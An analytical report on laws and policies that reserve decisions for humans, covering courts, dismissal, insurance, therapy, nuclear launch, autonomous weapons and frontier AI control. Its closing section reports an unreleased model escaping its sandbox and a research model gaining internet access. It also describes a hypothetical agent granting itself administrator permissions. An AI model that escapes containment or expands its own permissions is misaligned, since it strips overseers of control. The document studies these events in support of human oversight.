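Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. From December 2027, it will apply to the uses listed in Annex III. Article 26 adds duties for the deployers who choose the overseers. Together, the two articles cover some of the five tests better than others.

| Test | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
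|---|---|---|
| Authority | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output, and the deployer gives them the necessary authority | Whether managers discourage them from using it |
| Time | Nothing specific, though deployers must give overseers the "necessary support" | How long they get for each case |
| Independent information | Overseers can interpret the output and understand the system's limits | Whether they see evidence from outside the system |
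| Competence | Deployers choose people with the necessary competence and training, and the system lets them stay aware of automation bias | Whether the training works |
| Responsibility | Deployers assign oversight to particular people | Whether any of them answers for a particular result |

The Act is strongest on authority and competence. It is one of the few laws to name automation bias, but the case of the trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness of the bias does little to prevent it. The Act's largest omission is time for human review, which is also what costs a deployer the most.

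Article 14 also has a different purpose from Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 14 requires someone to be able to oversee the system, but it generally doesn't require a person to decide each case. An employer could meet that requirement with one trained supervisor who watches a CV-screening tool and can stop it. If the tool rejected applicants by itself, the employer would still need one of the exceptions in Article 22.

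The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as a police search of recorded footage for a face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds little if both people look only at the same two photographs, because the same resemblance will tend to fool them both. The Act lets EU or national law waive the two-person requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where that law considers it disproportionate.

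## Decisions reserved for humans in courts, work and health care

Article 14 of the AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, but it mostly doesn't specify who makes each decision. Other rules reserve particular decisions, such as passing judgment in court or dismissing a driver, for humans. These rules differ in how much of the preceding work software may do and in the consequences of breaking them.

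### Judges in the EU

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Recital 61 adds that AI may support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". AI may therefore help with everything that leads up to the final decision.

That sentence has limited legal force because it is in a recital, which explains the law and guides its interpretation but creates no duties of its own. No article of the Act bans automated judgments. From December 2027, a company that sells court software and neglects the high-risk duties can be fined. The Act has no penalty aimed at a judge who signs whatever the software writes, so a firm ban has to come from other law, such as national rules of procedure.

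The European Commission's draft guidelines go through the tools a court might use.

| Court tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts judgments or payment orders | Yes | It applies the law to facts |
| Picks precedents by analysing the facts of the case | Yes | It helps interpret the law |
| Finds precedents by keyword or area of law | No | It is a search engine |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible | Yes, even if staff check it | It assesses substance |
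| Sorts claims into types, such as inheritance | No | The task is procedural or preparatory |
| Transcribes hearings | No | It analyses nothing |
| Lists facts that a judge's draft judgment fails to address | No | It checks work a human has done |

The last tool is a good design, because the judge forms a view before seeing the software's. The draft is less convincing when it treats software that builds a timeline from the evidence as merely organising it, because choosing which events belong in a timeline is part of finding the facts. Suppose a tenant complained about mould in March and stopped paying rent in April. If the timeline omits her March message, the mould complaint looks like an excuse she invented later.

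The rules cover tools for judges and court-appointed experts, but not tools for the parties' lawyers, so the same program can be high-risk when a judge uses it but not when a lawyer does. California has separately banned lawyers from handing core work wholly to AI (Kobie, 2026, *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*).

### China and Kerala

In China, the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) prohibit AI from deciding a case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. AI results are for reference only, the person who decides is accountable, and judges may refuse AI assistance or stop using it at any time. The *Opinions* were still the principal guidance for Chinese courts in August 2025, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government.

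The same document encourages courts to use AI widely. It allows software to review evidence, suggest relevant laws and similar cases, draft documents, and separate simple cases from complex ones. Software may also warn court managers when a judgment departs from the usual standard. These warnings could expose careless or corrupt judges, but a judge who expects the software to alert her superiors has a reason to agree with it, which weakens her right to ignore it.

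The High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted a stricter policy for the state's district courts in July 2025. It forbids judges and staff from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment, which comes close to reserving legal reasoning for humans. They may use approved tools for supporting work such as translation if a qualified person checks the result. Courts must keep a record of every use of AI, but a judge who secretly uses a chatbot is unlikely to record it.

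### Evidence on judges who use software

In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomized whether a judge deciding on bail saw a risk score. A simple formula calculated the score from nine facts, such as the defendant's age and criminal record. The judge made the decision either way. Seeing the score changed the decisions very little.

In a later analysis, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the scores did not noticeably improve the judge's accuracy. Following the formula automatically would have been worse than letting the judge decide without it. These findings count against Huq's view that machines predict better than officials, at least for this formula. The experiment is sound because it used real cases and random assignment, but it covers only one county and a tool far simpler than a language model that drafts judgments.

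In 2025, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, a now obsolete OpenAI language model, a fictional war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. How sympathetic the defendant seemed influenced the judges, while the model followed precedent. Whether the model's behaviour is preferable depends on whether one wants judges to apply the law as written or to have room for mercy.

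### Dismissal in California

California's SB 947 reserves for humans the decision to discipline or dismiss an employee, which far more people are likely to face. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and from July 2027 it will restrict how employers use automated systems to make such decisions. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) calls it the first such law in the US.

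The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, forbids employers from relying *solely* on a system for these decisions. An employer may rely *primarily* on one, such as warehouse software that recommends firing a slow packer, if a human corroborates the result.

- The dismissal letter goes out automatically. The employer relied solely on the software, which is illegal even if the packer really is slow.
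- A manager starts from the recommendation, checks the packer's file and agrees. The employer relied primarily on the software. This is legal, but the employer must tell the packer so in writing and describe the data about her if she asks.
- A manager has already decided to dismiss her for repeated lateness, and the score only adds to the case. The employer relied on the software neither solely nor primarily, so it owes her no notice.

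If the manager can't corroborate the recommendation, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

The statute doesn't define "primarily". *California set to restrict AI use in the workplace*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, notes that for similar wording there is no clear guidance on where "primarily" turns into "solely". A manager who glances at the recommendation and signs could be relying on it either "primarily" or "solely".

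A more serious weakness is that the manager may corroborate the result with the same data the software used. Suppose a faulty scanner misses three parcels in ten. A packer who handles 100 an hour is logged at 70, below the target of 80, and a manager who checks the log will find that it supports the recommendation. Counting the parcels would reveal the fault, but the law does not require evidence from outside the system.

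Employers also have a reason to say that they don't rely primarily on a system, since they then don't have to give notice. The law partly prevents this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used a system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But an employee who gets no notice may never suspect that a system was used.

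The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper check costs $25 in a manager's time, skipping it saves money on average when the chance of a penalty is below 5%. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also seek punitive damages and legal fees in court, so a large employer risks more than the $500.

The law could have been much stricter. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version of a 2025 bill that would have banned even primary reliance. The governor vetoed that bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). Legislators then also weakened the new bill, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. They removed workers' right to sue for damages, replaced "worker" with "employee", and took "deactivation" out of the main duties. App-based drivers, whom California generally treats as contractors,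 will therefore probably get no protection.

### Suspension from a platform in the EU

Under Article 10(5) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, any decision to restrict, suspend or end a person's account or contract "shall be taken by a human being". The same applies to any other equally detrimental decision. The rule covers self-employed people, whom California left out, as well as employees.

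The rule is also simpler than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it has no exception for contracts or consent. A platform that automatically suspends a driver for suspected fraud, as Uber did, would break the rule even if the suspension lasted only an hour.

Software may still recommend a suspension, assign jobs and set pay, but the platform must tell people how the software does this. The platform must also give written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. Staff who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for overriding it. SB 947 protects employees who complain, but it has no similar protection for managers who disagree with the software.

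Most of this is not yet law for most drivers. A directive binds governments, and a driver generally can't enforce it against a private company until national law includes it. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to make that change, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (*Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026) reported that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

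*Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) notes that Germany's upper house had pressed the government for a national law. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late in passing the laws a directive requires, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers. Until the other countries pass their laws, drivers there can still rely on Article 22.

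There is some evidence that wrongful suspensions are common. Simet and Bacciarelli report that nearly a third of the platform workers Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared. This suggests that many people lost income before anyone checked the accusation, though it isn't an error rate for platforms in general.

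### Refusals by health insurers

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies the same idea to medical care. Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. The law forbids software to deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

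Software may sort requests and recommend an answer. It is slightly less clear whether software may approve a request by itself, because one sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a professional. But that sentence refers to an older provision about who may deny or modify a request, so the natural reading allows automatic approvals.

The duty to consider the patient's history matters because a doctor can sign a refusal after almost no review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna, using software, had refused over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to consider a patient's circumstances. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment.

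Private Medicare insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, according to the research group KFF. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of these refusals, but won at least partly in 81.7% of those appeals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so most of the other 2.8 million refusals may have been correct. But even if only one in five was wrong, about 565,000 mistakes went uncorrected. These figures include refusals made with and without AI. There seems to be no good study yet of whether SB 1120 has reduced wrongful refusals.

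### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois went further in August 2025 and reserved most of therapists' work for humans. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, nobody may offer or advertise therapy in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions or detect clients' emotions. It may do administrative work such as scheduling, and draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it.

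Only a human may therefore conduct the conversation, while the treatment plan is a reserved decision. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that isn't presented as therapy.

A ban on AI therapy protects people from bad advice, but it may also deprive them of help. Michael Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in a 2025 trial with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by 51% on average among the users with depression, a larger improvement than in the comparison group, which was on a waiting list. The trial therefore doesn't show that the chatbot was as good as a therapist. Researchers also monitored the conversations and could step in, which a commercial app might not do.

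The law bars companies from offering chatbots they have built and tested for therapy. People who can't afford a therapist can still talk to a general-purpose chatbot that nobody advertises as therapy, but it hasn't been tested for that use. Licensing the tested chatbots, and requiring them to pass emergencies to a human, would protect these people better than pushing them towards untested ones.

### Diagnosis without a doctor

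Elsewhere in medicine, regulators allow AI to work almost alone. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year, without a doctor interpreting the images first. In the trial behind the authorisation, the software detected 87% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared about 91% of those without it.

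The main benefit is access. In a trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues of 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the AI test on the spot completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist. If 100 patients had eye disease and attended at the same rates, the software would find 87 cases, while a specialist who never made a mistake would find 22, because the other 78 patients wouldn't turn up.

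Requiring a specialist to make every diagnosis would therefore leave 65 more people undiagnosed in this example. The exact number is uncertain because the calculation combines a trial of adults with one of young people, but the gap in attendance is far larger than any plausible gap in accuracy. The Illinois law includes no test of whether patients would see a professional at all.

### What each law reserves

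| Rule | Who must comply | What needs a human | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Recital 61 | Nobody directly | The final judgment | None of its own |
| Chinese court opinion | All Chinese courts | Every judicial decision | None specified |
| Kerala policy | District judges and staff | Every finding, order and judgment | Disciplinary action |
| SB 947 | Employers in California | Discipline and dismissal | $500 per violation, and possible court action |
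| Platform Work Directive | Platforms, through national law | Suspension, termination and similar harm | For data protection breaches, up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| SB 1120 | Health insurers in California | Denying, delaying or modifying care | Official penalties; a wilful breach by a health plan is a crime |
| Illinois therapy law | Anyone offering therapy | Therapeutic conversation and decisions | Up to $10,000 per violation |

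The laws on work and insurance reserve for humans only the decisions that harm the person affected. A platform's software may still reinstate a driver, and an insurer's may approve an operation. The court rules and Canada's rule on final decisions in high-impact cases require a human to decide, whatever the outcome.

This difference is justified because an insurer's approval usually harms no one, while a court has no outcome that is harmless to everyone. A civil judgment in favour of a landlord, for example, is a judgment against the tenant. The closest equivalent to an insurer's approval in court is an uncontested payment order, where the debtor doesn't dispute the debt. Automation is easiest to defend there, provided the debtor actually received the claim.

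### Granting without refusing

One reason to let machines approve requests but leave refusals to humans is that a wrongly refused patient suffers the harm herself and may be too ill to appeal. The argument that dignity requires a human decision is also much weaker for approvals, because hardly anyone who gets what she asked for complains that no human considered her case.

Letting software approve some requests also gives doctors more time for the hard cases. Suppose an insurer gets 10,000 requests, of which 9,000 are justified, and a doctor needs ten minutes for each. Reviewing them all takes 1,667 hours. If software approves 8,500, 2% of them wrongly, doctors have 1,500 left. They could spend half an hour on each and finish in 750 hours.

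Wrongful approvals also do harm. The software in this example approves 170 treatments that patients don't need. At $2,000 each, they cost $340,000, which other customers pay for through their premiums, and an unnecessary operation can injure the patient. Doctors would have approved some, but not all, of these treatments, so the software adds only part of this harm. In other fields, a wrongful approval can lead to someone else being injured. Software that reinstates a driver accused of assault puts passengers at risk, and software that releases a dangerous defendant puts the public at risk.

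A false all-clear can also be more dangerous than a false alarm. IDx-DR misses 13 of every 100 patients with the disease, who are then told to come back in a year. If the law let software declare people healthy but required a doctor to declare them ill, no doctor would check for these missed cases, which can lead to blindness.

Even software that is only allowed to approve requests can influence refusals. In the insurance example, 670 of the 1,500 requests left for doctors are justified. A doctor who knows that the software didn't approve these requests may expect them to be unjustified and refuse too many. The insurer could avoid this by mixing in some of the approved requests without marking them. That would also show how often the software approves treatment that a doctor would refuse.

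Software can also make some groups of patients wait more often than others. If it instantly approves 90% of justified requests from patients with common illnesses but only 50% from those with rare ones, patients with rare illnesses will wait for a doctor's review five times as often. If doctors later approve all these requests, a count of refusals would show no difference between the groups. SB 1120 forbids software to delay care, but it is unclear whether waiting for human review counts as a delay.

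The rule works best when a wrongful approval does little damage, can be reversed and doesn't harm third parties, as with a phone contract or a routine blood test. It can't work where places are limited. If a school has 100 places and software awards them all, it has also rejected every other applicant, even if it sends no rejection letters.

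## Weapons, nuclear launch and control over AI systems

Launching nuclear weapons, attacking with conventional ones and giving new powers to an advanced AI model are very different acts, but a single error in any of them can do very large, irreversible harm. Unlike a wrongly refused insurance claim, which can be paid late, a nuclear missile can't be recalled. A good average record therefore gives little assurance about the next decision.

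### Why a good record is not enough

Suppose software takes over a military decision that officers used to make. It saves one more life than the officers would in every 10,000 uses. But once in 10 million uses, on average, it makes an error that starts a war and kills a million people. Over 10 million uses, it therefore saves 1,000 lives but causes a million deaths.

A general who looked at its record would probably see only benefits for a long time. After a million uses, the software would have saved about 100 lives, and there would be a 90% chance that the fatal error had not happened yet.

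Testing doesn't solve the problem. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 10 million, the army would need about 30 million tests in a row without a failure. At 100 tests a day, that would take about 820 years. Simulations are much faster, but they cover only situations their designers thought of.

Even if a human reviewer caught nine in ten of these errors, the software would still cause 100,000 deaths per 10 million uses, 100 times the number of lives it saves. It would be safer not to connect the software to anything that can start a war.

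The same arithmetic limits how much confidence we can have in people. The world has gone 81 years without a nuclear attack, but that record is compatible with a risk of almost 4% a year. The case for human control therefore rests on what people can do when something looks wrong, such as waiting a few minutes or phoning the other side, rather than on a proven low error rate.

### Who may launch a nuclear weapon

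In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point. In a briefing archived by the American Presidency Project, a US official said the two countries had never made this statement before.

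The short statement does not provide for inspections, and it covers the decision to use the weapons but not the information used to make that decision.

US law is not much firmer. The defence authorisation act of December 2024 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act attaches no penalty to this policy. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but that Congress ended without passing it.

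Britain said in 2022 that it would keep human political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. In the same year, Britain, France and the United States jointly promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise is broader than the US–China statement because "informing" a decision includes the use of warning systems.

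Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are party to neither statement. Russia also inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, or "dead hand", meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. In an interview for *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy listed it among the things machines already control. Former Soviet officers have instead said that the system passes authority to a few people in a bunker, who make the final decision. If they are right, even Perimeter depends on human judgment, though the people in the bunker would have almost no information and nobody else to consult.

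### False alarms

AI in early warning matters even if a person always gives the launch order, because the decision depends on what the warning system shows. A missile can travel between continents in about half an hour. Satellites can detect the launch almost at once, but checking the warning, briefing the leader and carrying out an order take up part of that time, so the leader may have ten minutes or less to decide.

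In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm. He later said that he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov got it right because he had little trust in the system and had evidence from outside it.

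A better system would cause fewer false alarms, but officers would also have more reason to believe each one. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Convincing false alarms | Chance that leaders act on one | Mistaken launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old warning system | One in 20 years | 1% | One in 2,000 years |
| AI warning system | One in 200 years | 20% | One in 1,000 years |

In this example, the AI system is ten times as reliable, but the risk of an accidental nuclear war doubles. The new system would reduce the risk only if leaders acted on fewer than 10% of its false alarms. That is not a safe assumption, because automation bias grows as a system's track record improves.

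It makes sense for the leaders in this example to take an alarm from the new system more seriously. Suppose the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 in any year and both systems would detect it. An alarm from the old system would be real about 2% of the time, and an alarm from the new one about 17% of the time, so about five out of six alarms from the new system would still be false.

AI could also make nuclear war less likely by checking several kinds of sensor at once and giving leaders a few more minutes to decide, though that depends on how they use the time. The best safeguard is probably the one Petrov had, a second source of information that doesn't share the first one's software or data.

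### Meaningful human control of weapons

An *autonomous weapon*, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Critics want armies to keep *meaningful human control* over such weapons. The phrase has no agreed legal definition, but most definitions require that the people using a weapon understand what it will attack and in what conditions, can limit where and how long it operates, can stop it in time, and are accountable for the result.

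This doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each shot. Suppose an officer lets a drone attack any tank it finds within a ten-kilometre square of empty desert during the next hour. She doesn't choose the individual tanks, but she knows fairly well what will happen. She wouldn't know this if she gave the same order for a town and for a week, because refugees may arrive on the second day in tractors of a kind the drone wasn't trained to recognise, and it may mistake them for tanks.

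The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed limits on autonomous weapons in 2021. The US military has its own rules in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023.

| | ICRC proposal | Directive 3000.09 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that target people | Ban | Allowed after a review by senior officials |
| Weapons with unpredictable effects | Ban | Realistic testing must show that the weapon works as intended |
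| Place and time | Limits on area, duration and scale, and no use where civilians are present | The attack must stay within the time and area the commander intends |
| Human role | Supervise, step in and switch the weapon off | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| Legal force | None unless states adopt it | Binds the US military, but the Pentagon can change it |

Both the ICRC and the directive would allow a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, which is sensible because no sailor could react fast enough. The ICRC would ban a drone that searches for enemy soldiers, whereas the directive would require senior officials to review it before development and again before the military used it. The deputy defence secretary can waive those reviews in an urgent case.

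The Pentagon's word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. For some weapons, a decision made hours before the attack may count as an appropriate amount of human judgment. The directive therefore specifies who must approve a weapon much more clearly than what a person must do while the weapon is in use.

### The weapons talks in Geneva

Countries did not meet United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres's goal of starting negotiations on an autonomous weapons agreement by the end of 2026. A week-long conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but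 *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that diplomats couldn't agree on a specific mandate to do so.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both Russia and the United States. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement, but also a glass half full or half empty.

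The talks take place under a convention whose 128 member countries decide by consensus. Even if each country independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all 128 would accept it only 28% of the time. The countries with the most advanced weapons are also the most likely to object.

The supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and write one among themselves, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The treaty would not bind Russia or the United States, which stayed out of both earlier ones, but it could still make autonomous weapons harder to buy, sell and defend in public. Activists told ABC News that in a few places armies have already used drones that can strike independently. Waiting until every army depends on such drones would make rules harder to agree on.

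### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. President Trump publicly blamed Iran, but 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) attributes the deaths to an American missile and calls the strike the deadliest reported in the war.

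The cause is less certain. Erfan's headline goes further than the evidence, which comes from a Bloomberg investigation. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite pictures and staffing cuts. The public can't check any of these causes. The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

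The AI system is Maven, which the US company Palantir supplies to the military to help find and select targets. Newsweek reports that it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part Claude had played in the strike, if any (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). His second statement may well be true, which is worrying because a developer can't learn much from a disaster if it can't find out how a customer used its model.

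Nobody has shown that a machine chose the school without a person's approval. If Amodei is right about how the system works, somebody approved that target. But 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Several teams could have worked at once, and analysts may have prepared many of the targets long before the war, so that average is not a measure of how long anyone spent on each target.

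An army can choose to pay for time to check targets. Giving each of 1,000 targets an hour of one analyst's time takes 125 people working one eight-hour shift each, which is not many for a military that fires missiles costing well over a million dollars each. But the analysts would have to spend that hour examining new evidence, because an analyst who looks at the same old satellite picture as the software will reach the same conclusion.

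### Could precise machines spare civilians?

The best-known argument for autonomous weapons is humanitarian. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, exhaustion or revenge. A machine feels none of these, and because it can be risked more readily than a soldier, it can hold its fire until the target is clearly identified. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. If that happened, an army that insisted on human control as a matter of principle would kill more civilians than one that relied on machines.

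One reply is that hitting a target precisely is different from choosing the right target. The missiles in Minab apparently worked as designed. Better target identification might have saved people at the school, but more accurate missiles would not have.

Cheap and precise weapons may also tempt armies to attack more often, so total civilian deaths can rise even when deaths per strike fall. If 100 strikes kill two civilians each, 200 civilians die. If a new weapon halves the deaths per strike but the army makes 300 strikes, 300 civilians die, although the army can truthfully report that each strike is twice as safe.

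Some of the legal judgements are also hard to automate. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, which is a value judgement that no test can settle. Soldiers can also refuse an order to shoot into a crowd, whereas a government that controls a fleet of drones needs only a few willing operators. Critics also argue that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm, though a commander who chose to send an unpredictable weapon into a town is responsible for that choice.

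These replies don't defeat the humanitarian argument in every case. A fast machine that defends a ship at sea against missiles protects the crew and endangers hardly anyone else. The argument also supports some uses of AI that need no autonomous weapon. Software could check every planned strike against recent pictures, hospital records and maps of schools, and block it until a person had looked again. A mistake by that software would delay an attack, which can get soldiers killed, but it would not start one. An army whose main concern was sparing civilians would probably build this software first.

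### Who may release or stop an AI model

Conn's article discusses one of the principles that AI researchers drew up in 2017: "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The psychologist Joshua Greene told her that this would be hard to apply to flexible systems, because it is difficult to delegate anything open-ended without delegating everything. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to cut its computing bill and doesn't rule out changes to the agent's own permissions. The agent might then give itself administrator permissions to do the job, although nobody had decided that it should have them.

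Someone must make at least three decisions about an advanced model: whether to release it, whether to stop it, and whether to let it do more than before. Companies currently make all of these decisions themselves.

Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its models in September 2026. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than get around a rule. In the computing bill example, the agent would have to leave the bill as it was and report that it lacked permission. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even then, the company will need evidence beyond the code itself that its models behave as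 the code says they should.

OpenAI has twice had to use its authority to stop training. In August 2026, it paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). The pause included its largest planned reinforcement learning run (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it suspended all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

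In November, OpenAI described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, evidence-based arguments that the risk is acceptable, like those in aviation, but OpenAI admits that this is still an aspiration. According to a Chinese summary, IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior managers should review the document, and any one of them may veto the run. The run should also pause automatically if nobody responds to a serious alarm in time.

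This arrangement makes it easier to stop a run than to continue one, which is right because a dangerous run can do much more harm than wrongly blocking a safe one, which the company can repeat later. Suppose each of three managers would wrongly approve one dangerous run in five and wrongly veto one safe run in ten. If they judged independently, all three would approve a dangerous run less than 1% of the time, and they would block 27% of the safe ones. But the managers read the same document and work for the same employer, so they are likely to miss the same things, which makes the protection weaker than these figures.

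A halt order also works only on computers that the company controls. If the company publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download a copy, and the company can't stop those copies from running. Publishing weights, like launching a missile, can't be undone. That doesn't make it wrong for most models, but the decision deserves more scrutiny than a release the company can reverse.

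### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman would rather never build *superintelligence* (AI far more capable than people) than have humans lose control over the future.

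Their argument doesn't depend on the AI being hostile. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". People can hardly exercise authority over a system if they can't tell what they are approving, so a manager with a veto is in much the same position as the official in Perimeter's bunker.

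Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but companies could disagree about that in good faith.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by *perplexity*, which is how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He argued that a limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its predictions. A poor measure might still be better than none, unless it leads companies to develop dangerous capabilities that nobody is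 measuring.

### Speed and competition

Each of these promises is harder to keep when a rival is moving faster. An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, especially when jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator. A company that pauses may lose customers and staff. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Suppose a company believes that releasing a model now has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, say $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. If waiting six months would cost it $20 billion in sales, it is better off releasing the model now, even though the expected harm to the world is five times the sales it would lose by waiting. Its managers may still refuse to release it, but that would go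 against the company's financial interest.

Even if every company means well, some may not stop at a dangerous point. If each of five companies has an independent 90% chance of stopping, the chance that all five stop is only about 59%. Each company also knows that the others might not stop, which weakens its own reasons to stop.

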